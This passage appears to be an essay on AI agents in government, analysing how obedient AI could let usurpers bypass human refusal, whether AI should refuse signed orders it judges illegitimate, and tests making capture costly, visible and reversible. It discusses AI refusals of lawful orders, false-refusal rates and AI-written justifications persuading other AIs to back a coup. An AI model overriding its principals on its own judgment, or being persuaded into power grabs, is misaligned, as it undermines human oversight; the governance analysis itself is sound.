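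A trust anchor ends a chain of certificates much as a rule of recognition ends a chain of legal authority, since no other certificate authenticates it. But one administrator may be able to replace an anchor in a minute, while changing a rule of recognition means changing how thousands of people behave. A captor would have to win over many of them, mostly in public.

Hart's account explains what makes a legal system exist, and a dictatorship can have one too. Whether rulers respect limits depends partly on citizens. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In a simple version, a ruler who violates one group's rights survives unless a second group also resists. Suppose resisting costs a group 1 and successful resistance is worth 3 to it. If p is the chance that the other group joins in, a group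 resists when:

p × 3 > 1

Each group therefore needs to believe that the other has more than a one-in-three chance of joining. The ruler can lower that chance by rewarding one group for staying out, or by exploiting disagreement over what counts as a violation. Weingast concludes that democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that public, clear rules make coordination easier. For an AI, a rule such as "the root key changes only on the date set at the start of the term" is better than one that allows a change "in an emergency", because everyone can see when somebody has broken a rule with a fixed date. A public log also lets each group know that the others have seen the breach.

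### When obedient AI replaces the officials

Shared practice is the most convincing of these replies to the regress because it spreads control across many people. But it protects a state only while rulers need those people. Forethought's argument that the need for human cooperation limits a usurper applies here.

Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 3% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that at least one does so is:

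1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If AI agents that never refuse replace 90 of the 100 officials, the chance that at least one official refuses falls to 26%. If 100 copies of one model replace all the officials, and the model has a 3% chance of refusing that kind of order, the chance of any refusal could be as low as 3%, because the copies may all make the same decision. Real officials also influence each other, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

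The rule of recognition would also become easier to change, because much of it would be a setting in the verifier rather than a practice among officials. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that properly working machines are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". A verifier that stores a usurper's anchor will keep accepting the usurper's signed orders, whereas an official can stop recognising the usurper.

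Citizens' resistance would weaken too. If s is the chance that resistance succeeds when both groups join, a group resists only if p × s × 3 > 1. Once a ruler with automated police and tax collectors pushes s below one-third, resisting is not worthwhile even if each group is certain the other will join (p = 1).

Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, gave a less futuristic example in a personal essay, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. If AI replaced the staff of the US tax agency, its leaders could investigate their political enemies on a large scale without anyone leaking or disobeying. He thought models in March 2026 were arguably already close to being able to automate much of the agency's work.

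A state can keep part of this protection by leaving people in the steps where refusal matters most. If each person independently has a 3% chance of refusing, the state would need 23 people to keep the chance of at least one refusal above half. They also need time to think. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, warns that a human approver may receive more requests than anyone could examine, so that approval becomes "a click".

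### Should the AI judge legitimacy itself?

Another option is to have the AI refuse orders as a conscientious official would. Suppose a president's allies in parliament pass a law postponing an election indefinitely, and the president signs an order for the payment agent to stop funding the election commission. The signature is valid, and the order has a basis in statute.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want AI agents in government to refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever doing so served their principal. Henchmen are more dangerous in government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held accountable afterwards. They do not demand perfect obedience to every law, and would let an agent take some legal risk. An advantage of this standard is that elected legislatures,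 not AI developers, write the laws. But an agent that followed it might stop the commission's funding, unless it concluded that the new law was unconstitutional.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) go further in *Claude's Constitution*. They want Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. To assess legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can check the resulting power, and whether those involved are acting openly. They count indefinitely postponing a required election as illegitimate, and they don't want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on the law requiring it. Under these principles, Claude should refuse the president's order.

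Write V for the orders with valid signatures and J for those the AI judges acceptable. The AI then carries out only:

V ∩ J

Letting the AI refuse signed orders gives defenders an extra check, because a captor who has the keys must also deceive or retrain the model. Since the AI can only refuse, its judgment cannot make a forged order pass.

#### What the AI would get wrong

An AI may not know enough to judge its orders. Barak points out that an agent told to audit someone might be unable to learn that officials chose that person for political reasons, whereas a human employee goes home and reads the news. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude often has limited context, cannot always verify what people tell it and may be the target of deliberate deception. They therefore want it to prefer raising concerns or declining over more drastic action. Forethought adds that military leaders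 could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup.

Mistaken refusals could also outnumber correct ones. Suppose that ten of a million orders are illegitimate, and the AI refuses eight of them but also 0.1% of the legitimate ones. Fewer than 1% of its roughly 1,008 refusals would be correct, and officials would soon learn to ignore them. The AI's judgment is more useful for a few rare, extreme orders, such as arresting members of parliament, because a larger share of those would be illegitimate.

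#### Who would hold the new power

Critics argue that whoever trains the AI's judgment becomes the new root. Abiri observes that Anthropic alone decided what Claude should value, and that publishing its reasons does not give it democratic authority. In 2023 Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for an AI. Roughly half of their list overlapped with the company's, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine measures and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri also objects that models for the military need not follow the constitution, so the duty to refuse may be missing where it matters most.

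Abiri proposes instead letting the public help write the principles. This would make the choice of values more legitimate, but somebody would still run the consultation, and a developer would still train the model on the result.

An AI that can refuse lawful orders also has power over the government it serves. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* argued that an unelected executive should not decide how an elected government uses its weapons, and that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, the United States will not tolerate a company that keeps a veto. The second point is a good reason to expect governments to remove such checks, but it does not show that the checks are harmful. Responding to a related charge of hypocrisy, the podcaster Robert Wiblin said that people can support public oversight of AI without supporting a government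 that pressures a company to allow domestic mass surveillance, because they care about what the government decides as well as who decides.

Both sides describe a real effect of letting the AI judge signed orders. If its judgment works, the key holders and the model's developer would have to work together to get an illegitimate order carried out, but the developer alone could block a lawful one. This favours letting the AI judge orders that could do permanent harm, but probably not routine payments.

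The AI's refusal also needs a check. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. The AI should therefore hold a suspect order, publish its reasons and send the order to a court that had no part in issuing it. If the court approves the order, the AI should comply, except for a short published list of acts that no signature can authorise, such as firing on peaceful protesters. For the gravest orders, the state could require agreement from models by two unrelated developers. Neither developer could then push an order through alone, though either could block one.

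### Making capture costly, visible and reversible

A vendor may claim that its design leaves nobody to capture. One test is whether the AI would accept a forged order if everyone on the designer's list worked together. If it wouldn't, either the list leaves somebody out or nobody can change the system any more. If nobody can change it, the people who wrote it made all the decisions in advance and nobody can fix their mistakes, which was The DAO's problem.

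Since every design will have a minimal capturing group, the better aim is to make capture unprofitable. Let c_i be the cost of capturing party i, and v the most that a captor could take per day. If the others need t_see days to notice and t_undo days to regain control, money alone should not tempt a captor when, for every minimal group G:

Σ c_i > v × (t_see + t_undo)

where the sum covers the members of G. Suppose the cheapest group has three members who would cost €20 million each, and the agent can pay out €2 million a day. Capture then becomes profitable after 30 days. If it went unnoticed for 561 days, as the false certificates from Fina did, the captor could take more than €1.1 billion. Halving the daily limit would therefore deter a thief as much as doubling the cost of capture.

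An outside team should identify the group that would cost the least to capture, considering appointments, court orders and threats as well as bribes. If one person can dismiss all three members, the team should count only the cost of capturing that person. It should repeat the exercise after every election and change of ownership. The formula does not apply to someone who wants to rule the country, because they might consider almost any price worth paying. The number of people who must cooperate and the years it takes to replace them matter more against such a captor.

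To test visibility, someone adds an unauthorised trust anchor to a full copy of the system without warning its operators. The testers then measure how long it takes for someone outside the group assumed to be captured to notice the anchor and prove its presence to two other institutions. An alarm that only the captors receive does not count. The system passes if the proof arrives before the AI would have carried out an order under the false anchor.

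Reversibility can be tested by running a drill for each minimal group, in which everyone else tries to regain control without the group's keys, accounts or buildings. The drill succeeds only if the verifier and the bank both reject the captor and accept a genuine order. Nguyen similarly argues that a government's mandate is real only if the people who gave it can see how it is used and take it back.

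Restoring control cannot undo some harms, such as a death or a payment lost abroad. Orders that could cause such harm need a waiting period, a physical limit or a human step before the AI acts. The people who can restore control could also use the same procedure to seize it, so the designer should add them to the list of groups that could capture the system and estimate how hard they would be to capture. If they would be easier to capture than the group they guard against, the recovery plan has made the system weaker.
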